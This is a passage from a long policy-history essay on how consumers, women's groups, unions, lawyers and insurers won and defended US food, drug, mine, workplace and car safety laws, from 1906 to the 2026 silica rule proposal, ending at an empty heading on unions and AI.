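Some historians think the campaign had little to do with consumers. In *Wiley and the Whiskey Industry*, High and Coppin (1988) used Wiley's letters from 1904 to 1906 to show that straight whiskey makers supported the bill and blenders opposed it. They argue that consumers were just a talking point for both sides and that the law served private interests. Wiley was hardly neutral. In 1904 his bureau defined whiskey as a spirit aged in wood, which suited the straight whiskey makers, and he accepted gifts of whiskey throughout the campaign.

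The votes support half of this argument. Senators from straight whiskey states were more likely to vote yes in both years, even after allowing for party and ideology, as capture theory would predict. But the straight whiskey makers already supported the bill in 1903, when it failed. The difference by 1906 was pressure from doctors, women's groups and the president. If the temperance result is real, organized consumers helped pass the law rather than just providing an excuse for it.

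Temperance dues may reflect dislike of alcohol more than concern about food. The analysis includes a separate measure of evangelical Protestantism, which had no clear effect in either year, but this does not settle the question. Even so, talking about consumers would have done little for the distillers unless senators thought some consumers were paying attention. The producers gave the bill support in particular states, and the women made it harder to oppose elsewhere. Temperance campaigners and bourbon distillers could both support labeling while disagreeing about whiskey.

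### What the backers got

The distillers' victory did not last. Wiley tried to enforce the law in their favor, but he did not control the department. FDA's *Part I*, a history of the Act's enforcement, describes how the Secretary of Agriculture set up a board in 1907 to decide enforcement policy and a panel of outside scientists in 1908 to advise on additives. Both reduced Wiley's authority. In 1909 President William Howard Taft ruled that blenders could still call their product whiskey if they labeled it as a blend. Wiley resigned in 1912, and the career officials who followed had no particular loyalty to the producers who had backed the law.

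The women's groups and doctors fared badly on medicines. Wiley thought food was the bigger problem, and only 135 of the first 1,000 judgments under the Act concerned drugs. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the law the next year to cover them, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to cheat people. A defendant could escape by showing that he believed in his own remedy, according to FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981). Law and Libecap conclude that the bureau never successfully regulated the medicine industry, whose products had done most to arouse public concern.

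Enforcement on food was uneven as well. The chemists had failed to get their standards for individual foods into the Act, and judges found no legal authority for them. A company could therefore keep selling "fruit" jam made of water, glucose, grass seed and dye. The maximum fine for a first offense was $200, according to *The Pure Food Bill* (1906), a medical journal's summary. The bureau was small and struggled to win in court, so it offered firms technical advice and certified the quality of their products. This improved many foods, but mainly where the manufacturer also gained.

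The Act's backers kept lobbying after 1906. In February 1907, the National Consumers League was already fighting an amendment that it feared would damage the law. But lobbying could do little about a Supreme Court ruling on what a label meant, and it was a poor substitute for inspectors. The Act remained in force for 32 years with a large gap in it. Wiley's bureau, which eventually became the FDA, may have been the only backer to make lasting gains, and it stayed small until the late 1930s.

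### The 1938 Act

The campaign to replace the law began inside the government in 1933 and took five years. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the first bill, gives a detailed account in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, though he admits to being a biased judge.

Magazines had campaigned for the 1906 Act, but this time most of the press was silent or hostile, because the new bill would have regulated advertising and publishers feared for their revenue. In five years the *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on the front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The law barred the FDA from spending public money to lobby Congress, so it assembled an exhibit instead. The exhibit, which a visiting reporter called the "Chamber of Horrors", showed dangerous and fraudulent products that the agency could not act against under existing law.

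The women's organizations, whose members could now vote, did much of the remaining work. When the bill's supporters made concessions in 1934, the activist group Consumers' Research attacked the new version, and many liberals gave up on it. The women's groups were also disappointed, but they increased their efforts to get the best bill they could. In 1937 fourteen of them jointly criticized the version the Senate had passed. Cavers called their work "intelligent, persistent, and effective."

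Later that year a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a valuable new drug, sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent. It had checked the product only for appearance, flavor and fragrance. Cavers puts the deaths at between 73 and just over 90, while later accounts give more than 100. The FDA recovered almost all of the remaining stock, but it could legally seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", a word for solutions containing alcohol, when it contained none.

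The 1938 Act is a common example of what *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls the tragedy narrative, in which a shocking event rouses the public and politicians respond with a law. According to Cavers, however, there was seldom much doubt that Congress would pass something, and the real fight was over how much protection would be left in it. The deaths led directly to one important addition, a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it. None of the earlier drafts had contained that requirement, and Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if one of them had been law.

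In 1938 apple growers, who objected to limits on pesticide residues, got a House committee to add a clause to the bill that would have let any federal district court suspend a regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture said it would be better to keep the old law than to pass the bill with this clause. Consumer groups protested. The House passed the clause anyway, but negotiators from the two chambers softened it considerably. The reformers lost on advertising, which Congress left to the Federal Trade Commission, an agency with much weaker penalties.

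Cavers also offers a reason why such large industries did not kill the bill. Their sales depended on consumer good will, built through years of expensive advertising, and publicly defeating a safety law might have damaged it. Shoppers could not organize a boycott of products they had no way to identify, but companies still had reason to worry about what shoppers would think.

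## Mine and workplace safety: organized labor

Coal miners had more leverage than food shoppers because they could stop the supply of coal. In early 1969, tens of thousands of them went on strike over a lung disease without their union's approval, and by the end of the year the country had its strictest mine safety law yet.

### Farmington and the black lung strike

On November 20, 1968, Consolidation Coal's No. 9 mine near Farmington, West Virginia, exploded with 99 men inside. Twenty-one got out and 78 died. An explosion in the same mine had killed 16 in 1954.

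The United Mine Workers of America was the obvious group to demand a law, having called for safer mines since its first constitution in 1890. But its president, Tony Boyle, defended company officials after the disaster, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting. Miners had also been asking the union for decades to act on black lung, the lung scarring caused by breathing coal and rock dust. Boyle agreed in 1968 to support state recognition of the disease, but many miners had already lost patience with him.

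A few local union activists in southern West Virginia had begun holding small meetings about black lung that autumn, before the explosion. According to Facing South (1984), the companies, the medical establishment and a corrupt union hierarchy opposed them. Most miners who applied for workers' compensation for the disease were turned down, and many doctors said it was not a serious health threat. Three doctors who disagreed, Isadore Buff, Donald Rasmussen and Hawey Wells, toured the coalfields explaining the disease, and Clio, a guide to historic sites, says they were central to preparing a compensation bill. The activists formed the Black Lung Association and, according to e-WV, the state's online encyclopedia, hired a lawyer to supervise the drafting and lobby the legislature.

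On February 18, 1969, 282 miners walked out of a mine in Raleigh County. The strike spread across the coalfields within days, and by early March 45,000 miners were on strike, according to the Zinn Education Project's *Feb. 18, 1969*. On February 26, 2,000 miners protested at the state capitol, where Governor Arch Moore promised them a new bill. The legislature passed a compensation law in early March, and the miners went back to work once Moore signed it.

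The association had so few resources that a $1,000 gift from a sympathetic congressman, Ken Hechler, was worth announcing at a rally. The union had far more money and staff, but its leaders had not used them for this campaign. The strikers provided the leverage by giving up about three weeks' pay, and the doctors and the lawyer provided most of the expertise. The strike was also aimed at the union. According to the *Dissent* article *Black Lung Revolt in West Virginia*, the strikers blamed union officials for not fighting hard enough for safety.

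### The Coal Act of 1969

President Richard Nixon signed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act on December 30, 1969. It required at least four inspections a year at every underground coal mine and two at every surface mine, with fines for all violations and criminal penalties for deliberate ones. It also set health standards for dust and provided benefits for miners totally disabled by black lung.

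The Farmington explosion, which histories often treat as the cause of the Act, can explain the inspections and tougher safety standards. It does not explain why Congress also limited the dust that miners breathed and compensated men for black lung, a disease that takes decades to develop. Such slow harm rarely produces a single event that draws public attention. The activists and doctors linked black lung to the explosion, and the strike kept the disease in the news after the fire was out.

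Congress might well have passed some mine safety law without the strike. The Interior Department held a conference on mine safety within a month of the explosion, two months before the first walkout. The strike's effect on the state compensation law is much clearer, because the governor and legislature acted while the mines were shut.

The government was slow to hire enough inspectors to enforce the new law. Exactly a year after Nixon signed the Act, an explosion at Hurricane Creek, Kentucky, killed 38 men in a mine with a long record of violations. In 1972 the miners voted out their union president, Boyle, and elected Arnold Miller, a leader of the Black Lung Association. People who had fought for the law now ran the organization best placed to monitor its enforcement.

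### The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970

Most other workers still depended on state safety laws, which varied widely in quality. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a federal law in January 1968, but business groups led by the Chamber of Commerce fought it, and it never reached a floor vote in the House or Senate.

After Nixon offered his own bill in 1969, the argument was mostly about who would control the system. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and industrial unions such as the steelworkers wanted the Labor Department to write the standards, inspect workplaces and penalize violations. They expected to have the most influence there. Business preferred Nixon's plan, which had a separate board of presidential appointees write the standards. The unions also wanted inspectors to be able to shut down a dangerous operation immediately. The House labor committee's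 bill went further and would have let workers stay away from some toxic hazards without losing pay. Opponents called this "strike with pay", and the bill's sponsor eventually offered to drop the provision.

The unions' version nearly failed in November 1970, when the Senate only narrowly rejected an attempt to have an independent board set the standards. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, then proposed a compromise in which the Labor Department would write the standards and carry out inspections, but an independent commission would decide employers' appeals. The Senate passed the amended bill 83 to 3. A week later the House replaced its committee's bill with one close to Nixon's and passed it 384 to 5. Both bills passed easily, but they set up quite different systems. The negotiators mostly chose the Senate's, and Nixon signed the Act on December 29.

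The unions lost on shutdowns, since the government has to ask a court to stop work that puts people in imminent danger. They did win workers the right to request an inspection, to have a representative accompany the inspector, and to complain without being punished by their employer. These rights also apply in nonunion workplaces, but union workers are more likely to know about them and to dare to use them.

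The Act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) but set no minimum number of inspections. A factory might go many years without an inspection, while an underground coal mine must be inspected four times a year. Miners may have won more because they had just shown that they could stop production, though their work was also unusually dangerous.

### What unions do once a law is in force

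Reported injuries may not show whether union mines are safer. Nonunion miners may keep quiet about injuries for fear of losing their jobs, and some unions may encourage exaggerated claims. Either would make union mines look more dangerous than they are compared with nonunion mines.

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, dealt with this problem by separating injuries by how easy they are to hide. A company can dispute whether a sore back came from work but can hardly hide an amputation or a death. She studied 2,645 underground mines producing bituminous coal, the common soft kind, between 1993 and 2010. Using quarterly injury reports, she compared injuries per hour worked at union and nonunion mines, allowing for each mine's size, age, productivity, region, mining method and past record.

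| Type of injury | Rate at union mines, compared with similar nonunion mines | Union mines' share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nontraumatic (such as repetitive strain) | 35% higher | 42% |
| All injuries | 15% higher | 38% |
| Traumatic (such as fractures and burns) | 24% lower | 30% |
| Deaths | 65% lower | 21% |

The last column is a rough check that needs no statistical model. Judging by their average size, union mines did about 36% of the work, so they had more than their share of the injuries that are easy to hide and much less than their share of the deaths. We would expect this if union mines were safer and also reported more fully. The estimate for traumatic injuries is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 32%. The interval for deaths is wider, from 29% to 83%, because there were only 353 deaths in all.

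The main doubt is whether unions made these mines safer or whether the mines they organized already differed from the rest. Most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionize, which would mean Morantz's figures understate the benefit. But companies that neglect safety might also be the best at keeping unions out, which would mean the figures overstate it. Among the 164 mines that gained or lost a union, traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower with a union, which could easily be chance, though deaths were about 60% lower. Morantz puts little weight on this group because more than half of these mines had also been through some upheaval, such as a change of owner or a long closure. That is reasonable, but it leaves the evidence that unions caused the difference weaker than the main estimates suggest.

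Studies of the 1970s and early 1980s found no safety benefit from unions. Several found more reported injuries at union mines, and a National Research Council study of 1978 to 1980 found no relationship between unionization and safety. Poor data may explain some of these results. But when Morantz applied one early study's method to her own data, the results resembled her main findings, so the method probably didn't cause that study to miss a benefit. Her figures also show little difference in traumatic injuries between union and nonunion mines before 1999, and a gap of about a third after that.

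The benefit did not appear until 30 years after the law. Morantz's preferred explanation is that the union needed that long to train people. A union official told Morantz, "It can take a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture." Strikes and bad labor relations took up much of the 1970s. After Richard Trumka became president in 1982, the union spent more on training the safety committees at each mine. These committees do their own inspections, accompany federal inspectors and keep track of companies' appeals. Under the union's national contract, they can shut down a hazardous section of a mine, a power that Congress denied to OSHA's inspectors. Only the larger half of mines saw the benefit, perhaps because a small mine cannot keep a committee going.

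Unions also change how the government enforces the law. According to Morantz's summary of economist David Weil's study of mines in the early 1980s, inspectors came to union mines more often, stayed longer and issued more citations per visit. They gave union mines less time to fix problems, and the companies paid more per violation and had less success getting penalties reduced. In a 1991 study of manufacturing, Weil found that OSHA, too, was more likely to inspect union workplaces, inspected them more closely and fined them more.

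Weil's results are about enforcement, and more enforcement does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. In later data, Morantz found that union mines received the most extra scrutiny if they were small, but the safety benefit was greatest at large mines. The safety committees' daily work may therefore matter more than the extra inspections.

### The decline in membership

Union mines were becoming rarer just as their safety benefit was becoming visible. Unions represented workers at 18.4% of active underground bituminous mines in 1993 and 8.9% in 2010. They represented a higher share of miners, because union mines are larger. In the economy as a whole, about a third of employees belonged to a union in the mid-1950s. The official figures were 20.1% in 1983 and 9.9% in 2024.

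Cecil Roberts, then the union's president, told a House subcommittee that he represented every coal miner in the nation, whether or not they had joined (Roberts 2019). This is a free-rider problem, since nonunion miners benefit from lobbying that a shrinking membership pays for. Recruiting on safety has also become harder. Union officials told Morantz in 2010 that young miners were much less likely to come from mining families or to have grown up in towns that remembered the disasters.

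### The silica rule

Black lung became much rarer under the 1969 Act. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report for two Appalachian advocacy groups, put the rate at 30% of long-serving miners before the Act took effect and about 5% by the late 1990s. The disease has since returned. In August 2026 federal researchers reported it in 32.5% of long-serving miners in Central Appalachia, though the earlier figures seem to cover the whole country. The thick seams there are running out, so miners cut through more rock to reach thin ones, and the rock contains silica, which is far more toxic than coal dust. Regulators had tightened the limits on coal dust over the years, but silica had become the main hazard.

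A new silica limit first appeared on the Labor Department's agenda in 1998, according to Safety+Health's *Appeals court says unions can't intervene in lawsuit over MSHA silica rule*. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency for mines, issued one in April 2024. The rule halved the silica coal miners could legally breathe to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, which was already the limit in other industries. Coal companies had to comply from April 2025, and the projected cost to the industry was $8.2 million a year.

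The lawsuits came mainly from outside the coal industry. A trade group for absorbent clay, which is used in cat litter, led the challenge, and producers of stone, sand and gravel also sued. MSHA was still defending its rule in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mine Safety Agency Defends Silica Rule Against Clay Mining Group* (2025). In April, under the new Trump administration, the agency paused enforcement, and three days later a federal appeals court suspended the compliance deadlines until it could decide the case.

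The mine workers' and steelworkers' unions then asked the court to let them defend the rule themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Mine Safety Agency Rejects Union Intervention in Silica Suit* (2025) reports that MSHA opposed the request, arguing that the unions had applied too late and had not shown that the agency was failing to represent the public. The court turned down the unions and a group of medical associations, each in a single sentence, according to Balls & Strikes, a legal news site. At a rally in Washington that October, the mine workers' president, Brian Sanson, complained that the agency would not fight for the rule and would "prevent the union from stepping in to do that job for them" (quoted by Public Health Watch (2025)). The next month, MSHA told the court that it would reconsider parts of the rule.

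The rule's defenders in 2025 and 2026 were miners, their families and doctors, as in the coalition of 1969, but this time the union's leaders joined them. They went to court, held rallies and lobbied Congress, but they did not stop production. Many of the people with the strongest reason to strike no longer can. John Robinson, vice president of the National Black Lung Association, was diagnosed with black lung at 47 and is now 60, according to Myers (2026), in *As black lung surges, Trump administration cuts back protections for miners*. Low union membership cannot be the whole explanation, because membership was just as low when the Biden administration issued the rule. A weak constituency could get a rule from a sympathetic government but could not make the next government defend it.

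Congress repealed OSHA's ergonomics rule in 2001 but has not repealed the silica rule. MSHA proposed revising the silica rule on November 10, 2026, a week after the midterm elections. The revision would keep the 50-microgram limit, and the agency says it would protect miners better, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026). *MSHA Silica Proposal* (Barab, 2026), a hostile but detailed analysis, describes two changes in how MSHA would enforce the limit. The agency would add a 21% margin for measurement error, so a mine would violate the limit only if a reading exceeded about 60 micrograms. And it could cite a mine for exceeding the limit only if its own inspectors took the samples, whereas the 2024 rule also let it act on samples that companies had collected. Some allowance for error is reasonable, but *Trump-Vance admin's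 proposed silica dust rule decimates black lung protections* (Radmacher, 2026), a press release from an environmental group, says this one is larger than the industry had requested.

Relying on inspectors' samples is a bigger problem when inspectors are scarce. According to a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026), MSHA had 1,409 employees, 14% fewer than Congress had funded. The letter also cites a report that special inspections of mines with poor records fell by 75% in the first five months of the administration. Mining deaths rose from 26 in 2024 to 33 in 2025, but with numbers this small, the increase could be due to chance. OSHA has also become more lenient. In July 2025 it extended a 70% reduction in fines, previously for employers with up to 10 workers, to those with up to 25.

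MSHA is accepting comments on the silica proposal until January 11, 2027. The agency is enforcing the older, looser limits until the court lifts its suspension.

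## Car safety: consumer advocates, lawyers and insurers

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars. People injured in cars had no union, and no organization like the women's clubs took up their cause. In *Safety Sells* (2005), a history of the airbag, Albaum found no evidence of a broad consumer movement pressing for safer cars. The industry on the other side made, sold and maintained cars, which accounted for about a fifth of the economy. Yet the Senate passed the bill 76 to 0, and the House passed the final version 365 to 0.

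Doctors had been asking for federal regulation for ten years before Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out. Nader still mattered a great deal, and many people credit his book for the law. Lecker (2021), in an encyclopedia entry, also credits it with starting the American consumer rights movement.

### The doctors' case

In the early 1950s, most road safety groups still blamed drivers for crashes and asked for better roads, stricter policing and more driver education. A few doctors and researchers focused on what happened to people inside the car. Claire Straith, a plastic surgeon in Detroit, had treated so many faces injured by car interiors that he designed a padded dashboard. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War, ran a crash injury project at Cornell's medical school. In 1952 a study with the Indiana State Police linked most fatal rural crashes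 to occupants being thrown from the car. Most of the people who died inside had hit a door, the steering assembly or the windshield.

William Haddon and James Goddard, two public health doctors, used the term "second collision" for the occupant hitting the inside of the car after the car hits something. The idea was politically useful because a few manufacturers could make the second collision less deadly by changing their designs, while preventing the first meant changing the habits of tens of millions of drivers. Haddon and Goddard also preferred "passive" protection, which works without the occupant doing anything.

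In 1955 the American College of Surgeons asked carmakers for stronger doors and seats, softer interiors and seat belts. Later that year the American Medical Association urged the president to seek a law creating a national body to regulate car construction. These societies had expertise and prestige but little power over carmakers, who mostly did as they liked. Ford did promote safety features in 1956, but Chevrolet outsold it, and many in the industry concluded that safety does not sell, though some Ford executives thought their sales would have been even worse without the campaign.

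Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, held hearings on car safety in 1956 that the press barely noticed. The House then passed a bill three times to require safety features in cars the government bought. The bill got through the Senate committee in 1964 only because the chairman, Warren Magnuson, wanted Roberts's help with a bill on medical care for fishermen. Roberts lost his seat that autumn, but officials used his law to draw up a list of 17 safety devices, which gave Congress a basis for the first standards for everyone's cars.

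### Nader, General Motors and the Senate

Road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. In March 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on what the federal government should do about them. According to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), his subcommittee questioned 46 witnesses over the next year. At one televised session, Senator Robert Kennedy asked the leaders of General Motors how much the company had spent on safety research in 1964. They said $1.2 million; GM's profit that year was $1.7 billion. GM later said the right figure was $193 million, but the first answer had already hurt the company.

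Nader was a young lawyer who had advised the Labor Department for $50 a day and then helped Ribicoff's staff without pay. In his book, published in November 1965, he brought together the crash researchers' findings and attacked GM's Chevrolet Corvair, which he said tended to go out of control and roll over. GM was already facing many lawsuits over the Corvair, and it hired detectives to investigate him. It later said it wanted to find out whether he was working for the people suing it.

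The detectives looked into much more than that. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes a secretly recorded conversation in which GM's hired lawyer asked for information on Nader's politics, friends, drinking and sex life. In February 1966, two men followed Nader into a Senate building and asked a guard where he had gone. When Ribicoff's chief counsel heard about it, he told the senator, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." On March 22, GM's president, James Roche, apologized to Nader at a nationally televised hearing.

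Congress might well have passed some law without the scandal, since President Johnson had proposed a bill on March 2, a week before GM admitted to the investigation. But his bill would have let the government set standards only if it found, after two years, that existing ones were inadequate. Ribicoff and Magnuson already wanted to go further. After the hearing, the carmakers gave up their opposition and hired an experienced Washington lawyer to negotiate, while Nader advised the other side. The final Act required the government to issue standards and manufacturers to notify buyers of safety defects. The scandal probably did more to strengthen the law than to get it passed, much as the sulfanilamide deaths did in 1938.

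This helps explain why a rich industry with only a few large firms was defeated, a result that troubled Posner. The carmakers had little lobbying presence in Washington in 1966 and were used to dealing with state governments. They also cared about their reputations, so a televised hearing could put some pressure on them. Even so, they got several things they wanted. Congress rejected criminal penalties, let manufacturers choose how to meet each standard, and preempted inconsistent state standards, which saved them from building different cars for different states.

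Nader sued GM over the investigation and settled in 1970 for $425,000. He promised to spend what was left after expenses on monitoring the company, and said GM was "financing their own ombudsman." The money helped support the watchdog groups he was building in Washington. He and the publisher of *Consumer Reports* helped start the Center for Auto Safety in 1970, and he founded Public Citizen the following year. Both groups were still involved in disputes over car safety rules 30 years later.

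Trial lawyers took the second-collision idea to court. In 1968 a federal appeals court allowed a man injured by a Corvair's steering column to sue GM, even though the column had not caused the crash. Since the early 1970s, people have sued carmakers for the additional injuries that a defect allegedly caused in a collision, according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994). The lawyers usually take a share of any award, so an injured person can sue a large company without paying in advance or recruiting anyone else. This is also part of the appeal of lawsuits over chatbots.

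### The airbag dispute

The first standards, issued in 1967, required seat belts in all new cars, but few people wore them. The government therefore turned to passive restraints, either airbags or automatic belts that stayed attached to the door and closed around the occupant. By 1983 it had issued about 60 official notices on the subject.

| Year | What happened to the requirement |
|---|---|
| 1972 | The Transportation Department requires passive restraints in the front seats of cars built after August 1975 |
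| 1974 | Congress bans a temporary alternative, the seat-belt interlock |
| 1976 | Secretary William Coleman suspends the requirement and proposes a trial of up to 500,000 cars |
| 1977 | Secretary Brock Adams restores it, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration rescinds it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rules that the rescission was unlawful |
| 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole issues a new rule, starting in September 1986 |
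| 1991 | Congress requires airbags by statute |

The interlock prevented a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. It worked fairly well. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, 44% of drivers with an interlock wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8% of drivers whose cars had only a buzzer and a light. But people hated it. By October 1973 the government had received over 400 letters about the interlock, and estimated that more than 98% were hostile. The next year the House voted 339 to 49 to ban the requirement.

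Unlike most safety rules, the interlock irritated millions of voters every time they started their cars. Its supporters hardly tried to save it and concentrated on defeating another part of the House bill, which would have guaranteed carmakers the option of using ordinary belts instead of passive restraints. The insurer Allstate bought newspaper advertisements about a doctor who survived a high-speed crash in a car with airbags. Other insurers, the Center for Auto Safety and doctors' groups lobbied too. The final law left out the guarantee, but it required hearings on any passive restraint rule and gave Congress 60 days to veto it. The lobbying kept an airbag rule possible, which few voters had strong feelings about yet, but it could not save the interlock, which they disliked.

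The Reagan administration took office in 1981, when 200,000 auto workers were unemployed, and it wanted to relieve carmakers of regulations. In 1977 regulators had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but carmakers now planned to use automatic belts in 99%, most of them easy to detach. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, argued that people would detach the belts, so the rule would cost about $1 billion a year for little benefit. Joan Claybrook of Public Citizen objected that this reasoning let carmakers kill the rule by choosing the worst way to comply.

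State Farm, another large insurer, sued. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice Byron White wrote for the Supreme Court that an agency revoking a rule must give a reasoned explanation. He added that if detachable belts were useless, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, which NHTSA had not considered. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered airbags. Four of them thought it had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts, and wrote that a new administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently.

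State Farm's win made NHTSA reconsider the requirement but did not restore it. The agency could have tried to rescind it again with better reasons. The official in charge of reviewing regulations at the White House budget office thought this might work, but the Transportation Department's top lawyer thought the Court had made it nearly impossible. State Farm was also lucky that Dole, who became transportation secretary in 1983, liked airbags.

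### Dole's trapdoor

Dole's rule required passive restraints in 10% of each company's new cars from September 1986, rising to all of them from September 1989. But under a clause critics called the "trapdoor", the government would drop the requirement if states containing two-thirds of the population passed laws by April 1989 requiring people to wear seat belts.

The carmakers set up a group to lobby for state seat belt laws. Supporters of airbags then lobbied for them too, but tried to make each law fail at least one of Dole's conditions, such as a minimum fine of $25, so that it would not count. This largely worked. Many states passed belt laws, but too few of the laws qualified, so the passive restraint rule took effect. The strategy also had a drawback, because most of the laws did not let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, which makes belt laws less effective. Even so,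 belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 79% in 2003.

The rule also gave extra credit for airbags, and NHTSA temporarily let carmakers comply with an airbag for the driver and an ordinary belt for the passenger. Then airbags became popular. In March 1990 two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia and both drivers walked away, which Chrysler publicized in a large television campaign. By the 1994 model year, 91% of car models had airbags. When Congress made airbags compulsory in 1991, carmakers objected mainly that the law named a particular technology, and they won a slower timetable.

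Airbags might have spread without a rule requiring them. European buyers began asking for them in the early 1990s, when Europe had no such rule. Albaum replies that the Europeans were responding to American experience, and that airbag makers were disappearing in the early 1980s for lack of orders. He was an officer of an insurer that supported airbags, so he is not neutral, but his argument is convincing for the 1980s. By 1991 the carmakers had redesigned their cars and were advertising airbags, so they had much less reason to want the requirement repealed.

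The 1984 rule later helped carmakers in court. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that people could not sue Honda for leaving an airbag out of a 1987 car, because the government had deliberately given manufacturers a choice. A safety rule can therefore reduce trial lawyers' leverage, even when it requires less than they want.

### Why insurers kept fighting

Most drivers had little reason to follow a regulatory dispute for 15 years, but insurers were paying for injuries every day. In 1983 the Transportation Department estimated that airbags would save between $72 and $215 in insurance costs over a car's ten-year life, depending on how well they worked. That is a small saving for each driver, but for an insurer covering 10 million cars it adds up to between $720 million and $2.15 billion, easily enough to justify a lawsuit.

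In a competitive market, though, much of the saving should eventually reach customers as lower premiums, so the financial motive is weaker than these totals suggest. State Farm refused to promise a discount for airbags until it had seen how they affected claims, and NHTSA used that refusal against it in court. Persuasion also mattered. Haddon, the government's first car safety chief, became head of the insurers' research institute in 1969 and spent years convincing company lawyers that passive restraints were better. When State Farm's general counsel asked his chief executive to approve the lawsuit, he argued that the rule would benefit public health and save the company money.

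Insurers could also pay for the evidence they needed. In 1981 they hired William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, who calculated that abandoning the rule would cost the country about $4.5 billion more than it saved. Like the boiler insurers, they had a business reason to employ experts in preventing harm, and they had the resources to wait.

Insurers were not always dependable, however. Liberty Mutual designed two safer cars in the 1950s, but when manufacturers ignored or mocked the cars, insurers left car design alone for a decade. Allstate led the campaign for airbags throughout the 1970s, but its chairman did not want to lead an attack on the Reagan administration, so State Farm had to. Insurers took no position on the 1991 statute.

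The insurers' interests also differed from those of the consumer groups. In the 1990s airbags killed a number of children, mostly in low-speed crashes. The insurers' institute, like the carmakers, wanted to keep a test that allowed gentler airbags. Public Citizen and the Center for Auto Safety wanted a tougher crash test because they feared gentler airbags would not protect adults without seat belts. In 2000 the government chose a compromise.

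### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new standards had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that drivers have less reason to be careful when a crash is less likely to kill them. If a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, but the driver responds by driving fast enough to have twice as many crashes, the driver is in as much danger as before and pedestrians are in more. Peltzman used data from before the standards to predict how many people would have died without them, and found that the actual total was about the same. An increase in pedestrian deaths seemed to have offset the fall in deaths among people in cars.

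This is a serious objection to the whole approach of the 1966 Act, but Peltzman's study, like the steamboat one, had no comparison group.

Later research is mixed. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner (1995), in *Are Drivers of Air-Bag-Equipped Cars More Aggressive?*, tested the idea with insurance data. Reason's *Nanny State* (1996) reports that cars with airbags from the 1989 to 1993 model years had higher injury and collision claims than cars without them. That fits Peltzman's theory, but it would also happen if people who expected to crash were more likely to buy airbags. Early airbags also caused minor injuries in about half of the crashes where they inflated, which could explain some of the injury claims. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared states as they adopted seat belt laws, which gave them a better comparison than Peltzman had. In 2003 they reported that wearing belts reduced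 deaths overall, though by less than the government claimed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers were more dangerous to others. Some drivers probably do take more risks in safer cars, but this seems unlikely to cancel out the whole benefit.

The benefits were still smaller than supporters had promised. In 1984 NHTSA expected airbags alone to cut front-seat deaths by 20% to 40%, but in 2001 it estimated a 14% reduction for drivers. By January 2004 it credited airbags with saving almost 14,000 people and blamed them for killing 133, including 41 children. These estimates start from the crashes that happened, so they would miss any extra crashes caused by riskier driving. Evans (2004), in *The dramatic failure of US safety policy*, put the reduction in all American road deaths in 2003 at almost 5%.

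Claims about what the 1966 Act as a whole achieved need even more caution. The Center for Auto Safety has credited it and related rules with an 80% reduction in deaths and more than 3.5 million lives saved by 2014. The number of deaths fell by far less than 80%, so the figure must refer to deaths per mile, and it seems to credit the rules with the entire decline. Mashaw and Harfst point out in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that NHTSA's own research attributes much of the decline to factors other than safety technology.

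### The limits of the consumer movement

In the 1970s consumer groups asked Congress for a federal agency that would argue for consumers before other agencies and in court. Taxpayers would have paid for the lawyers and analysts that consumers rarely organize to hire, which would have avoided the free-rider problem. The House rejected the bill to create it in February 1978 by 227 votes to 189, although Democrats had a large majority and President Carter supported it. Business groups had learned from their earlier defeats and lobbied hard against the bill. Nader's groups could still embarrass a company, but in any one district they had few supporters who would punish a representative for voting no.

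Mashaw and Harfst describe how NHTSA lost important court cases over its standards, while judges readily upheld its recalls of defective cars. By the mid-1980s it had mostly stopped writing new standards and was ordering recalls instead, though recalls have had no demonstrable effect on overall safety. When it returned to writing standards around 2000, it mainly required technology that carmakers were already installing. The 1966 Act was still in force, but NHTSA seldom used it for its original purpose of making carmakers develop safety technology they did not want. Consumer groups had full-time staff watching the agency but could not reverse this.

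The largest American consumer organization, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, avoids the free-rider problem by selling product ratings. It has millions of paying members, most of whom want the ratings, and has taken in more than $200 million a year in recent years. It spends most of that on testing and publishing rather than politics. Public Citizen, which depends more on donations, has roughly a tenth of the income, and the Center for Auto Safety is much smaller still.

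## Unions and AI since 2023

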